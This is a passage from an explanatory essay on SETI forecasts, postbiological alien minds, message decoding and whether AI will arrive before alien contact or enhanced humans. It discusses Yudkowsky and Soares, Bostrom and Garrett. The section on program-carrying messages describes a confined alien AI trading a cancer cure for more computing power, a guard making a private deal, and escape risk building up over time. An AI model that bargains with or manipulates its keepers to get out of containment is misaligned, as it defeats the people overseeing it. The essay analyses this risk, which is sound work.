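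According to the SETI League, an organisation of amateur searchers, Shostak himself said his forecast did not consider how powerful the transmitters are, how often they are switched on, or whether our telescopes cover the right frequencies. Any of these could delay a detection by centuries, even if he is right about the number of civilisations.

### What sixty years without a detection implies

In *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (2023), the physicist Claudio Grimaldi tries to estimate how long we might wait for a signal without guessing the number of civilisations. He treats each emission as a shell of radiation that expands from its source at the speed of light. The longer the emission lasts, the thicker the shell. We can detect an emission only while its shell is passing over the Earth.

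Grimaldi then supposes that astronomers have found nothing because no shell has crossed the Earth in the 60 years since searches began. If emissions start across the Galaxy at an average rate of Γ per year, the chance of such a gap is about e^(−60Γ), so high rates are unlikely. The result doesn't depend on how long the emissions last, which nobody knows. Grimaldi finds with 95% confidence that the Galaxy produces fewer than one to five emissions per century, depending on which rates one thought likely beforehand.

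For someone who began with the most optimistic view, in which every rate up to 100 a year was equally likely,

chance of no crossing in the next x years ≈ 60 ÷ (60 + x)

The chance that a signal reaches us within ten years is then 10/70, or 14%, and rises to 50% after 60 years. Under Grimaldi's less optimistic starting assumptions, the median wait is 170 or 1,800 years. These are waits for a signal to arrive, and detecting it would take longer because astronomers would still have to look in the right direction at the right frequency.

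A more hopeful possibility is that signals have already reached us and gone unnoticed. In *Undetected past contacts with technological species*, Grimaldi (2026) calculates how many signals we must have missed since 1960 for there to be a 95% chance that one is detectable today. If emissions last much longer than 65 years and a small share s of their sources lies within range of our telescopes, the number is about 3/s. If one source in 10,000 is within range, that means about 30,000 missed signals.

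For sources within a few hundred light years, the required number can exceed the number of habitable planets in that region. Yet by Shostak's more optimistic figure, our nearest neighbour is within that distance. Grimaldi concludes that the best prospects are several thousand light years away, and that even there we should expect only a few detectable signals.

Both calculations assume that civilisations appear independently and at a fairly steady rate. Grimaldi's results would be too pessimistic if many had appeared near us recently, but there is no particular reason to think that they have.

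### Why there is no trend line

AI forecasters can check each new model against the trend in time horizons, even if they disagree about what level counts as AGI. Astronomers working on SETI have no such trend in results, but they can measure how many stars, frequencies and hours they cover, and this coverage will keep increasing. *The Square Kilometre Array Will Revolutionize the Hunt for Alien Life* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a much larger radio telescope that is being introduced in stages. But nobody knows how much searching is enough, so astronomers can't distinguish a search that is 90% of the way to a detection from one that will never succeed.

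A forecast therefore depends almost entirely on prior beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a detectable signal exists, and that finding it would take between 1 and 10²⁰ times as much searching as astronomers have done so far, with each power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase in searching, which would take about 20 years if capacity doubled every two years, would then have a 0.5 × 3/20 = 7.5% chance of success. Someone who also starts at 50% but thinks the range covers only five powers of ten would expect a 30% chance from the same search. Another 20 years without a detection would do little to show which of them was right.

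## Would an alien sender be a superintelligent machine, and could we understand it?

If astronomers ever detect another civilisation, it will probably be older than ours. Humans have used radio for only about a century, and a radio search cannot detect a civilisation that has not yet invented it. Unless nearly all civilisations end soon after inventing radio, few of those we could detect will be in their first hundred years of using it.

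Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, turned this into a calculation. They assume that many civilisations are short-lived and a few last very long, with lifetimes that follow an exponential curve. One might then expect to meet one of the many short-lived ones. But a civilisation that transmits for a million years is a thousand times as likely to be on the air when we look as one that transmits for a thousand. Similarly, few of the trees that ever sprout live for a thousand years, but a visitor to an old forest sees plenty that have. Allowing for this,

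chance that a detected civilisation is older than ours = e^(−100/τ)

where τ is the average lifetime in years and 100 is our own age. The chance is 37% if civilisations last 100 years on average, 90% if they last 1,000 and 99% if they last 10,000.

Nobody knows τ, so Kipping and colleagues averaged over a range of values. They found that we are more likely to discover a civilisation older than ours than a younger one, as long as the range extends to at least 2.7 times our own age, or about 270 years. If it extends to 10,000 years, their model gives a 92% chance that the civilisation we discover is older.

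The conclusion would reverse if civilisations became so hard to detect as they aged that we were less likely overall to find long-lived ones. Kipping and colleagues doubt this, because our own satellites, pollution and energy use are becoming more visible even as less radio leaks into space. They expect older civilisations to have better technology, but caution that age doesn't guarantee it.

### From older to artificial

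Several writers go further and expect an old civilisation to be postbiological, meaning that its intelligence began in living things and now runs on machines. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, based this expectation on three premises. Intelligence could have appeared in our Galaxy four or five billion years ago. Technological civilisations can last far longer than the century ours has lasted. Culture changes much faster than genes, so in the long run culture determines what minds become.

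Dick supports the third premise with his Intelligence Principle, which holds that a society will improve intelligence whenever it can, or fail to do so "at its own peril". He expects machines to take over within about 1,000 years of the first computers. If the biological phase lasts 1,000 years and the machine phase a billion, only about one technological civilisation in a million is still biological.

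Seth Shostak made a similar case in what he admitted was "a very speculative talk", according to Air & Space Magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider says the change may take only a few hundred years. She names Martin Rees among those who share her view that the greatest intelligences may be postbiological. In *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) suggest that older civilisations passed their own Singularity long ago, and that their machines might prefer the cold and dryness of space to the surface of a planet.

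The step from old to artificial assumes that other species build AI and that the machines outlast them. A simple ratio shows how much each assumption matters:

machine civilisations for each biological one ≈ p × machine lifetime ÷ biological lifetime

Here p is the share of biological civilisations that build lasting machines. Dick's figure of a million to one assumes that p is 1. If only one species in a thousand builds such machines, machine civilisations still outnumber biological ones by a thousand to one. But if one species in ten builds them and they last only 10,000 years, the numbers are equal. The argument can therefore hold even if many species never build AI, as long as the machines last for an extremely long time.

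We have no evidence that machine civilisations outlast biological ones. Schneider and Dick point out that machines can be repaired and copied, and tolerate vacuum and radiation better than bodies do. Machines could therefore last a long time, but a machine civilisation could also destroy itself. Humans, the only example we can study, have not yet built AGI, let alone been replaced by it, and Dick concedes that there is no accepted theory of how cultures evolve.

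Dick's Intelligence Principle is also doubtful as a general law. The United States already prevents clinics from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, even though editing might one day raise intelligence. Dick thinks such restraint may not last over the very long term. He may be right, since it could be enough for one society to abandon it. A few centuries of restraint on one planet would not prove him wrong.

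Even a machine sender need not be superintelligent. A simple automatic beacon could keep transmitting long after its builders had died out.

### A simulation of machine and biological minds

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to put numbers on the question. He ran the Drake equation twice, once for biological civilisations and once for AI, drawing each term at random from a wide range at least 100,000 times. He assumed that AI is harder to produce, because a species has to pass an extra hurdle to build it. He then tried three combinations of lifetimes:

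| Median lifetime, biological | Median lifetime, AI | Galaxy dominated by AI | Dominated by biological minds | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 1,000 years | 100 million years | 75% | 3% | 22% |

AI comes out ahead every time, largely because of how De Visscher counts. He treats the Galaxy as dominated by AI if a draw produces at least one AI there, however many biological civilisations it also produces. In the second row, AI still comes out ahead even though biological civilisations are about 100 times as numerous. His reason for counting this way is that AI would spread much faster than living things. That is plausible, but the Drake equation has no term for spreading, so the simulation cannot test it.

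In the first row, AI and biological minds are about equally common, because AI's longer life roughly makes up for the extra hurdle. The longer life and the hurdle are both inputs too. De Visscher also finds a 99.5% chance that AI dominates the observable universe, but there are so many galaxies that almost anything possible will have happened somewhere. When he made the origin of life far less likely, AI's share of the Galaxy fell to 3.5% and biological minds' share to 1.5%.

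De Visscher suggests that we have heard nothing because AIs would regard detectable signals as a waste of resources and avoid sending them. If so, the first alien mind we detect could be biological even if most minds in the Galaxy are machines.

### Quiet machines and loud disasters

The physicist Frank Wilczek, as described on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, gives another reason advanced minds might be hard to see. Light travels about three centimetres during one step of a 10-gigahertz computer. Parts of a mind that need to exchange up-to-date information at that speed can't be much further apart, so the fastest minds would be small. Wilczek also expects advanced quantum computers to work best where it is cold and dark. A civilisation of this kind might go unnoticed between the stars.

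One reader of the website objected that a civilisation is not a single agent. Even if nearly all its members were content to stay small and quiet, a few might want to use the energy of the stars, and a few would be enough. This is a strong objection to any theory in which all aliens make the same choice. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) avoids it by proposing that selection favours inconspicuous civilisations, which are the ones that survive whether or not anyone decides to hide.

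Gale and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations communicate using quantum entanglement, so we could not pick up their messages. This idea is less convincing, because under known physics entanglement cannot carry a message without an ordinary signal as well.

If most civilisations are quiet, the first one we find may be very unlike the rest. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) points out that this often happens in astronomy. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbited a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 known by December 2025 do. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although fewer than 1% of all stars are. In both cases, astronomers first noticed what was easiest to detect.

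Kipping's model compares civilisations in a loud phase with those in a quiet one:

loud detections ÷ quiet detections ≈ η × (loud power ÷ quiet power)^(3/2)

Here η is the fraction of their combined lifetimes that civilisations spend being loud. The power 3/2 arises because a source four times as bright is visible twice as far away, and therefore across eight times the volume of space. If civilisations are loud for a millionth of the time, loud ones dominate the detections once they are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones. A civilisation that lasts 10,000 years would then be loud for about four days, and would have to release 1% of its lifetime's energy in that time.

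Kipping thinks the brightest event a civilisation like ours could produce would be a global nuclear war. Our first evidence of another intelligence might therefore be its destruction, from which we could learn little about how clever it had been.

The age argument can still hold if every civilisation is loud only once, in its last days. The age at which we see it is then its full lifetime, and if lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the chance that this exceeds 100 years is again e^(−100/τ). But the civilisation might be gone by the time we detect it, leaving no superior mind to meet.

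An older sender therefore seems likely if civilisations can last at least a few centuries. A machine sender is plausible, but its probability depends on lifetimes that nobody can estimate. Whether the machine would be superintelligent depends on its purpose, which a signal might not reveal.

### Detecting, decoding and conversing

Astronomers could detect an alien transmitter years before they had a telescope large enough to read what it was sending. Software often finds a faint tone by adding up its power over several minutes, which erases any faster changes that might carry a message.

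If they did recover a message, they would have to decode it. In April 2016 the astronomer René Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, tested this by posting a mock message of 1,902,341 zeros and ones on Twitter and Facebook. Readers could make sense of it in stages:

1. The number of digits is 7 × 359 × 757, all prime numbers, which suggests arranging them as seven pages, each 359 digits wide and 757 high.
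2. The second page counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists prime numbers, which shows how the message writes numbers.
3. On the other four pages, each digit is a black or white dot, and together they form pictures.
4. Two numbers at the top of each picture give a length and a time, in units based on constants of physics. On the first picture, the length is the signal's own wavelength, so readers could check that they had the right unit.

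Heller asked six questions, such as how tall the senders were (2.45 metres) and how long they lived (180 years). He received more than 300 replies within about a month, and 66 had the right answers. About half of these 66 came from people working independently, and the rest came from people who had help from online discussions.

Earlier tests were much smaller. In 1962 Frank Drake sent nine colleagues a picture written in binary and got one reply, from Bernard Oliver, who had realised it was a picture and sent back another, of an olive in a Martini glass. About a year later an engineer who had seen Drake's message in a magazine for code-breakers worked out what it meant. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a more successful test, in which Busch wrote a message of about 75,000 digits and Reddick decoded it accurately.

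These results show that people can decode a well-designed message without a key, and that many amateurs together may do it quickly. But the senders were all human and shared the readers' mathematics and their habit of representing objects in flat pictures. Heller acknowledges that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth.

A conversation would be harder still, because radio waves travel no faster than light. If a civilisation were 500 light years away, a question sent in 2027 would bring an answer in 3027 at the earliest. A signal reaching us from there today would have left in the 1520s, so its senders could not have known that humans would develop radio. Our oldest broadcasts have travelled only about 100 light years, so a reply to them could have reached us by now only from within about 50 light years.

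Shostak thinks our nearest neighbour is probably 200 to 1,000 light years away, so each exchange would take between 400 and 2,000 years. Dick cites a remark by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan that such delays would matter less to very long-lived beings, which could include machines. But a mind's patience would also depend on how fast it ran. One that thought a million times faster than a human would experience 1,000 years as a billion.

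Dick concludes that machines may talk to one another and that we may only overhear them. He also thinks they would be more interested in receiving signals from young civilisations than in sending any, because they would want to learn how different cultures develop. An overheard message would be harder to decode than Heller's, because nobody would have designed it for beginners.

### Would aliens think like us?

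In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that we could converse with aliens if they wanted to cooperate. His first argument is that every mind has limited time, space and materials, so it needs economical ways to represent objects, causes and goals. Without some notion of an object, for example, every scene would look entirely new and a mind could never learn from experience.

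His second argument is that some ideas have no simple alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted. Minsky inferred that any evolving mind that tries out simple processes will come across counting long before it finds some strange substitute.

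He supported this with a puzzle. If you try to invent an arithmetic without the number 4, two plus two must equal something else, say 5. Then 5 has to be even, and 7 and 9 must change too. By the end, you have only renamed the old numbers. Aliens with anything like arithmetic would therefore have ours.

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", and they don't fully support his conclusion. They make it likely that we could recognise an alien's numbers, and so begin to read a message like Heller's, but they don't show that we could follow the rest. Minsky accepted that communication might fail with minds far beyond ours, because his reasoning may hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution. He hoped that we would still share ways of keeping track of space and time.

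Others doubt even this much. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that natural systems such as the weather already perform sophisticated computations, but without anything we would recognise as a purpose. If complexity alone doesn't reveal a mind, we might mistake an alien mind for a natural process. Two researchers in Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part III* suspect that we might be unable to understand some alien societies, such as a collective whose members had no sense of self. They think we might at most exchange useful facts about astronomy.

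The writer Michael Chorost compares our position to that of people who cannot read puzzling over Wikipedia on an iPad. Centauri Dreams reports that he hopes we would do better, because science has taught us that everything can in principle be explained. Software has verified the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, but people cannot yet read it. We might similarly be able to verify parts of an alien message without understanding why they were true.

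### Messages that carry programs

Senders who knew about the delay might transmit something that could answer questions on arrival. The communications engineer Brian McConnell asks whether a message could consist of computer programs, perhaps complex enough to produce a conscious mind when run. People could then talk to the program without waiting 1,000 years for each reply, and if it were superintelligent, they would have built a superintelligence from the sender's design.

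The roboticist Hans Moravec and the risk researcher Alexey Turchin have described a more sinister version, which spreads like a virus. The recipients build the machine the message describes, and the machine then broadcasts the message to other stars. Such messages could become common even if very few civilisations wrote them, because each machine built would send out more copies.

The physicist Richard Carrigan proposed studying alien signals on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that no such quarantine is certain to work. Readers could print a simple picture and study it on paper, but a long message would probably be compressed, and unpacking it would mean running the sender's instructions billions of times. Hippke and Learned imagine an alien AI confined to a computer on the Moon, with bombs ready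 to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. Its keepers might accept and begin trading with it, or a guard with a dying daughter might make a private deal.

Hippke and Learned add that any constant risk of escape eventually becomes a near certainty. At 1% a year, the chance of an escape is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a hundred. This assumes that people keep the machine running. They could limit the risk by switching it off after a fixed time, but they would have to resist whatever it offered them.

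The danger is probably small. A sender 500 light years away could not know how our computers work, so its program could not infect them by itself. The message would first have to teach people its programming language, and they would then have to choose to build a machine that could run it.

A large program would also need a fast link. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 trillion bits. It would arrive in about six months at a million bits per second, but in 500,000 years at one bit per second, which is roughly what a faint tone one hertz wide might carry. A much shorter program might be enough if it could improve itself, as in an intelligence explosion, but nobody knows how short it could be.

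Despite their paper's title, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives. They judge the risk to be very small and the possible benefit very large. They say that only someone unwilling to take any risk would have to destroy complex messages.

### What astronomers have agreed to do

The current guidance is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. It replaces a version from 2010, which had itself updated the original principles of 1989. A task group began the revision in 2022 and invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft, according to Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*. The principles are voluntary, and they ask astronomers to do the following:

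- **Check the signal first**, ideally with several telescopes and more than one organisation. Discoverers need not reveal that they are checking, although they may have to speak up to correct rumours.
- **Announce a confirmed discovery promptly** to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The formal report should include the data and any information found in the signal.
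- **Keep the evidence safe** in at least two places in different parts of the world, and seek international protection for the signal's frequency.
- **Send no reply** until international consultations have taken place, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies.

The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says the update responds to deepfakes, misinformation and the harassment that discoverers might face. It also plans a permanent committee to advise on the consequences of a discovery.

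If the senders were 500 light years away, consulting for ten years before replying would lengthen the first exchange by only 1%. But the declaration leaves the consultation procedure to a separate agreement, which nobody has yet reached. It also does not cover messages that people send before any detection. Schneider considers sending them reckless until we know that superintelligent AI is no threat to us.

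The declaration also has no rule about programs in a message. Its commitment to openness would make a quarantine like Carrigan's difficult, because astronomers would publish the contents for anyone to study. Anyone with enough computing power could then try to run an alien program, and the no-reply principle would not apply because they would not be sending a reply.

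## Which route is likely to come first, and does the order matter?

People will probably build a superintelligence before they receive an alien message that could contain one, because AI is the only route on which researchers can already measure rapid progress towards minds more capable than ours. Avi Loeb asked in The Debrief whether we would first recognise superhuman intelligence in AI or in aliens. AI is the more likely answer, though nobody can be certain.

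| Route | What is still missing | What sets the pace | Evidence so far | Range of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reliable judgment, and superhuman ability in fields without quick answers | Chips, ideas, and how much AI speeds up its own research | Frequent tests of new models | From 2027 to after 2100 |
| Embryo selection or editing | Eggs and sperm from stem cells, or safe editing of many variants | Stem-cell biology, laws, and about 25 years of growing up | Genetic studies and animal breeding | First adults in about 2064 on an optimistic schedule, or 2080 for editing |
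| Brain implants | A way to improve thinking itself | Surgery, trials, and knowledge of how brains store ideas | Trials in paralysed people | Kurzweil's 2030s to 2045, with no measured trend behind them |
| Brain emulation | A complete human brain map, and the rules by which synapses work and change | Microscopes and experiments on living tissue | A mapped fly brain and partial models | An even chance by 2064, if it ever happens |
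| Alien contact | A detectable sender, and a telescope pointed the right way | How much astronomers search, and what the senders do | More than 60 years without a confirmed signal | Shostak's 2036, to centuries from now or never |

The dates are for different events. Most of the AI forecasts concern machines that match or outperform people at nearly all work, and superintelligence might come later. The genetic dates are for the arrival of a few extraordinary adults. A detected signal might not change who directs events on Earth.

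### A race with constant chances

A simple model shows how the order depends on the estimates. Suppose that superintelligent AI has the same chance of arriving every year, that alien contact has its own constant chance, and that neither affects the other. If a is the yearly rate for AI and c the yearly rate for contact,

chance that contact comes first = c ÷ (a + c)

This is like drawing one ticket a year from a box of 1,000, where 35 tickets stand for AI, one stands for contact and the rest are blank. A blank only delays the outcome, so contact comes first one time in 36.

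A median wait of 20 years for AI corresponds to a rate of ln 2 ÷ 20, or about 3.5% a year. The table also gives results for a shorter and a longer wait.

| Median wait for AI | Yearly rate for AI | Contact first, at 0.1% a year | Contact first, at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13.9% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 3% | 22% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 7% | 42% |

These numbers are illustrative. A yearly chance of 1% gives a median wait of 69 years for contact, which is very hopeful. Even Grimaldi's most optimistic case gave a median wait of 60 years just for a signal to reach the Earth. A yearly chance of 0.1% gives a median wait of almost 700 years. In the model, contact is also certain to happen eventually. If there is only a 50% chance that a detectable sender exists, the figures for contact halve, so 22% becomes 11%.

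A constant yearly chance doesn't fit enhanced children, because none of them could be an adult researcher next year. They can come first only if AI still hasn't arrived when they grow up. If the median wait for AI is 20 years, the chance that it arrives after 2064 is a little over a quarter. The chance that enhanced children come first is lower than that, because repeated embryo selection would also have to work and be permitted.

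Human brain emulation also looks less likely than AI to arrive before 2040, with a 2.4% chance in Sandberg's model compared with 36% for AI under the same assumption.

### How the routes affect one another

The routes affect one another, and AI has the most influence on the others. In 2019 Gale and colleagues cited predictions that self-learning programs would search astronomical data for puzzling radio bursts and medical data for combinations of genes that cause disease. Neural networks have since found candidate signals and traced neurons in brain images. Better AI could also speed up the stem-cell research that repeated embryo selection needs.

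This help would mostly come too late to change the order. If AI made signal searches ten times more productive, but only in the last few years before superintelligence, the searches would have little time to find a signal first. AI also cannot make children grow up faster or make light from a distant transmitter arrive sooner.

Work on enhancing or emulating people could also advance AI. Bostrom expected enhanced people to bring machine superintelligence closer. He also predicted in The Conversation that work on brain emulation would probably produce AI modelled loosely on the brain before it produced a faithful copy of anyone.

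A superintelligent machine might remove one motive for listening for alien signals. According to an anonymous web page (SETI Nuggets Editor, 2020), such a machine might supply the same scientific knowledge as an alien encyclopedia, so building one would be like growing our own extraterrestrials. That could be true of knowledge in physics or medicine, but without evidence from the sky, no machine could tell us whether anyone else exists.

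### The case for enhancing people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to reverse the likely order. They propose, in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, shutting down frontier AI development and using the time to make some people more intelligent. Those people would then work on the alignment problem, the problem of building an AI that reliably has the goals its makers intend.

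Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot tell a real solution from one that merely sounds good. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were close to making gold. Alchemists could be wrong for centuries without endangering everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with a superintelligence to be fatal. They hope that people enhanced to be a step or two smarter than Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own errors before suffering the consequences. They also consider humans "pre-aligned", since an enhanced person would still have a human brain and human emotions.

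Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives more reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). One is a reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence is probably safer. It is less obvious than he suggests that lower intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk, because a less able humanity might take longer to build dangerous AI. His better argument is economic. If millions of very able people were already curing diseases and inventing cheap energy, companies would find it harder to justify taking risks with AI for the same benefits.

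He also argues that a ban on AI might only delay it, because governments can detect large data centres but would find it much harder to stop theorists who work with ordinary computers. Enhanced people might then find a more lasting solution.

### Would there be enough time?

Benson-Tilsen concedes in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. But he argues that speeding it up is still worthwhile because nobody should be confident that AGI will come so soon. Suppose there is a 5% chance of AGI each year, and that enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those dates:

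0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 12.9% − 7.7% ≈ 5%

With a yearly chance of 10%, the gain is about 1%. Both results assume that AGI would otherwise kill everyone and that the enhanced people would certainly succeed. If each assumption is only 50% likely to be true, the 5% falls to just over 1%. The stakes are so high that this could still justify some research, but the plan probably would not work.

Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this problem by stopping AI first. They say enhancement cannot run alongside an AI race, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to do the work itself. The ban would have to last until at least the 2060s. If it had a 3% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 40 years would be only about 30%.

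Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that it would be faster unless the programme were enormous. Geneticists can study the many people already alive, whereas anyone testing a new brain treatment might wait a year to learn whether it had helped one volunteer. He expects a long series of such experiments. Researchers could test a treatment's safety in animals, but animals are a poor guide to whether it would make a person better at mathematics.

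People disagree even about how long the genetic route would take. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one person guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong methods technically possible within five to ten years, after which the children would have to grow up. Another expects about 50 years, because researchers would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before they made larger changes to the next. The slower schedule would be much safer for the children.

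### Would smarter people make AI safer?

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects objections to his own case. The most serious is that enhancement might speed up AI research more than alignment. Many fairly able people can improve AI in parallel, because they can try ideas and measure the results. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments to run, and their progress may depend on a few exceptional people who are also patient and good at finding faults in their own reasoning. AI companies could also pay enhanced graduates far more than safety organizations could.

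Intelligence may not bring wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One reader observes that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is evidence that intelligence alone won't change people's priorities, but it is weaker evidence about whether people far above that level could solve the technical problem if they chose to work on it.

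Inequality could make matters worse. Benson-Tilsen assumes the technology will be open to everyone, partly because he thinks restricting it would be unfair and would cause conflict. Even then, the first large group of enhanced people might stick together, make the same mistakes and persuade others to trust them too much. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They suggest choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and placing them in well-designed institutions. But selecting a small group would conflict with open access.

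A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* prefers the opposite order, in which people build a safe AI first and use it to develop enhancement quickly and safely. This would probably be better for the people being enhanced. But it would not serve Yudkowsky and Soares's purpose, because someone would have to solve alignment without enhanced researchers.

Enhancing people first therefore depends on a ban lasting decades and a method of making them much more intelligent without harming them. Nobody has shown that either is feasible. Someone who thinks alignment is beyond today's researchers may still prefer this route to continuing the race.

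### Bostrom's preferred order

In 2014 Bostrom also favoured enhancing people first, so that more competent people would oversee the transition to superintelligence, but his preference did not depend on a ban. Among the ways of building AI, he preferred a mathematical approach that forced programmers to understand their system. He worried that huge amounts of hardware would let them succeed without understanding it, which is closer to how modern machine learning works.

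Bostrom was less sure about emulation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of the reading guide to his book, emulated people might inherit human values and be easier to understand than other machines. But a crude emulation might do useful work without preserving much of the person's character, and the technology could lead to brain-like AI that nobody understood. If emulation succeeded, people might still face a second transition when the emulations built a more capable AI. The first transition would probably be safer, but he found the combined risk hard to judge.

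In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when AI should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die of something and a superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that, on his assumptions, development could raise people's expected lifespan even if it had a 97% chance of causing extinction. Someone with 40 years left would gain on average if the remaining 3% chance gave them more than about 1,300 years of life.

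The best delay in his models is usually between a few months and several years. A longer delay is justified only if safety research moves at an intermediate pace, because very fast research soon lowers the risk and very slow research leaves little to gain by waiting. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

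Such a pause is far too short for a generation of enhanced children. Many people alive today would die before those children grew up, so a 40-year plan looks poor from their point of view. If future generations count too, a 40-year delay matters little compared with extinction, and the plan could easily become the better choice. Bostrom notes at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out this wider question and that other important factors would also affect the best timing overall.

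The mathematician Olle Häggström was 58 when he replied in *Full speed ahead*, and he is one of the existing people whose interests the paper considers. He calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65. A small chance of an extremely long life can produce an average gain in lifespan, but people may reasonably refuse that gamble.

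### Does the silent sky warn us about AI?

The astronomer Michael Garrett argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI could be the Great Filter, the obstacle that stops civilisations from spreading across space. He expects superintelligence to take decades to develop, but self-sufficient settlements on other planets to take many decades or even centuries. Until then, one disaster can destroy a whole civilisation. AI weapons might escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers were a nuisance and release a deadly virus.

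Garrett therefore suggests that civilisations remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the biological terms, his version of the Drake equation becomes

N ≈ 0.01 × L

where L is that lifetime in years. The Galaxy would then contain only one or two such civilisations at a time, and SETI would be unlikely to have found them.

A short lifetime can explain why radio searches have failed, but it is harder to explain this way why nobody has spread across the Galaxy. In the same equation, a new civilisation appears every 100 years. If that rate had held for ten billion years, there would have been 100 million civilisations, and AI would have had to stop every one of them from spreading. If the biological terms are much smaller, there may have been no other civilisations, which would explain the silence without AI.

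A superintelligence that killed its makers could colonise space, and Kenzi Amodei argues in *Superintelligence 27* that it would be just as visible as they would have been. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) quotes Robin Hanson making the same point about hostile AI. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space and might spread through the Galaxy, and treats their absence as further evidence of a filter. That reasoning works if a nuclear war destroys both the machines and their makers, but not if a superintelligence survives its own attack.

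*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* argues that either the filter lies behind us or AI that can spread through space is very hard to build. If civilisations at our stage could easily build such AI and the filter were not behind us, we would see their machines. Progress by late 2026 makes it less plausible that the AI itself is very hard to build, but nobody has built machines that can reproduce in space.

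Supporters of an AI filter can reply that the machines hide or collapse, as *The dark planet* proposes. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* describes Martin Rees and Mario Livio's suggestion that machines may have no urge to expand because natural selection did not shape them. Like other answers to the Fermi question, these explanations would have to hold in nearly every case.

Hiding might not be enough either. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev calculates that accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large nuclear reactor generates in half a day. Even cautious machines might send out a few probes as backups or observatories, so Ivliev takes the lack of any known artefact in the solar system as evidence that no old machine civilisation arose within reach. This evidence is fairly weak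 because astronomers have hardly looked for objects that small.

We can therefore learn little from the silence about the danger people fear most. An AI that spreads would leave visible traces whether it was hostile or friendly, so the lack of traces doesn't make either kind more likely than the other. The silence is some evidence for AI that destroys its makers and then stops, but only if other civilisations got as far as building AI, and nobody knows whether any did.

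Another argument for continuing to build AI, made in a Daily Maverick article (2024), is that halting might leave humanity defenceless against an extraterrestrial AI. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, considers this threat neglected. But in the scenarios Hanson and colleagues worked through, the chance of meeting an expanding civilisation within six million years was 1% or less. Spread evenly, that is less than one in ten million over a 50-year pause. An AI a few decades old might also be little use against one millions of years older.

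### What people could influence

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell uses the story to criticise people for building AI without thinking about the consequences.

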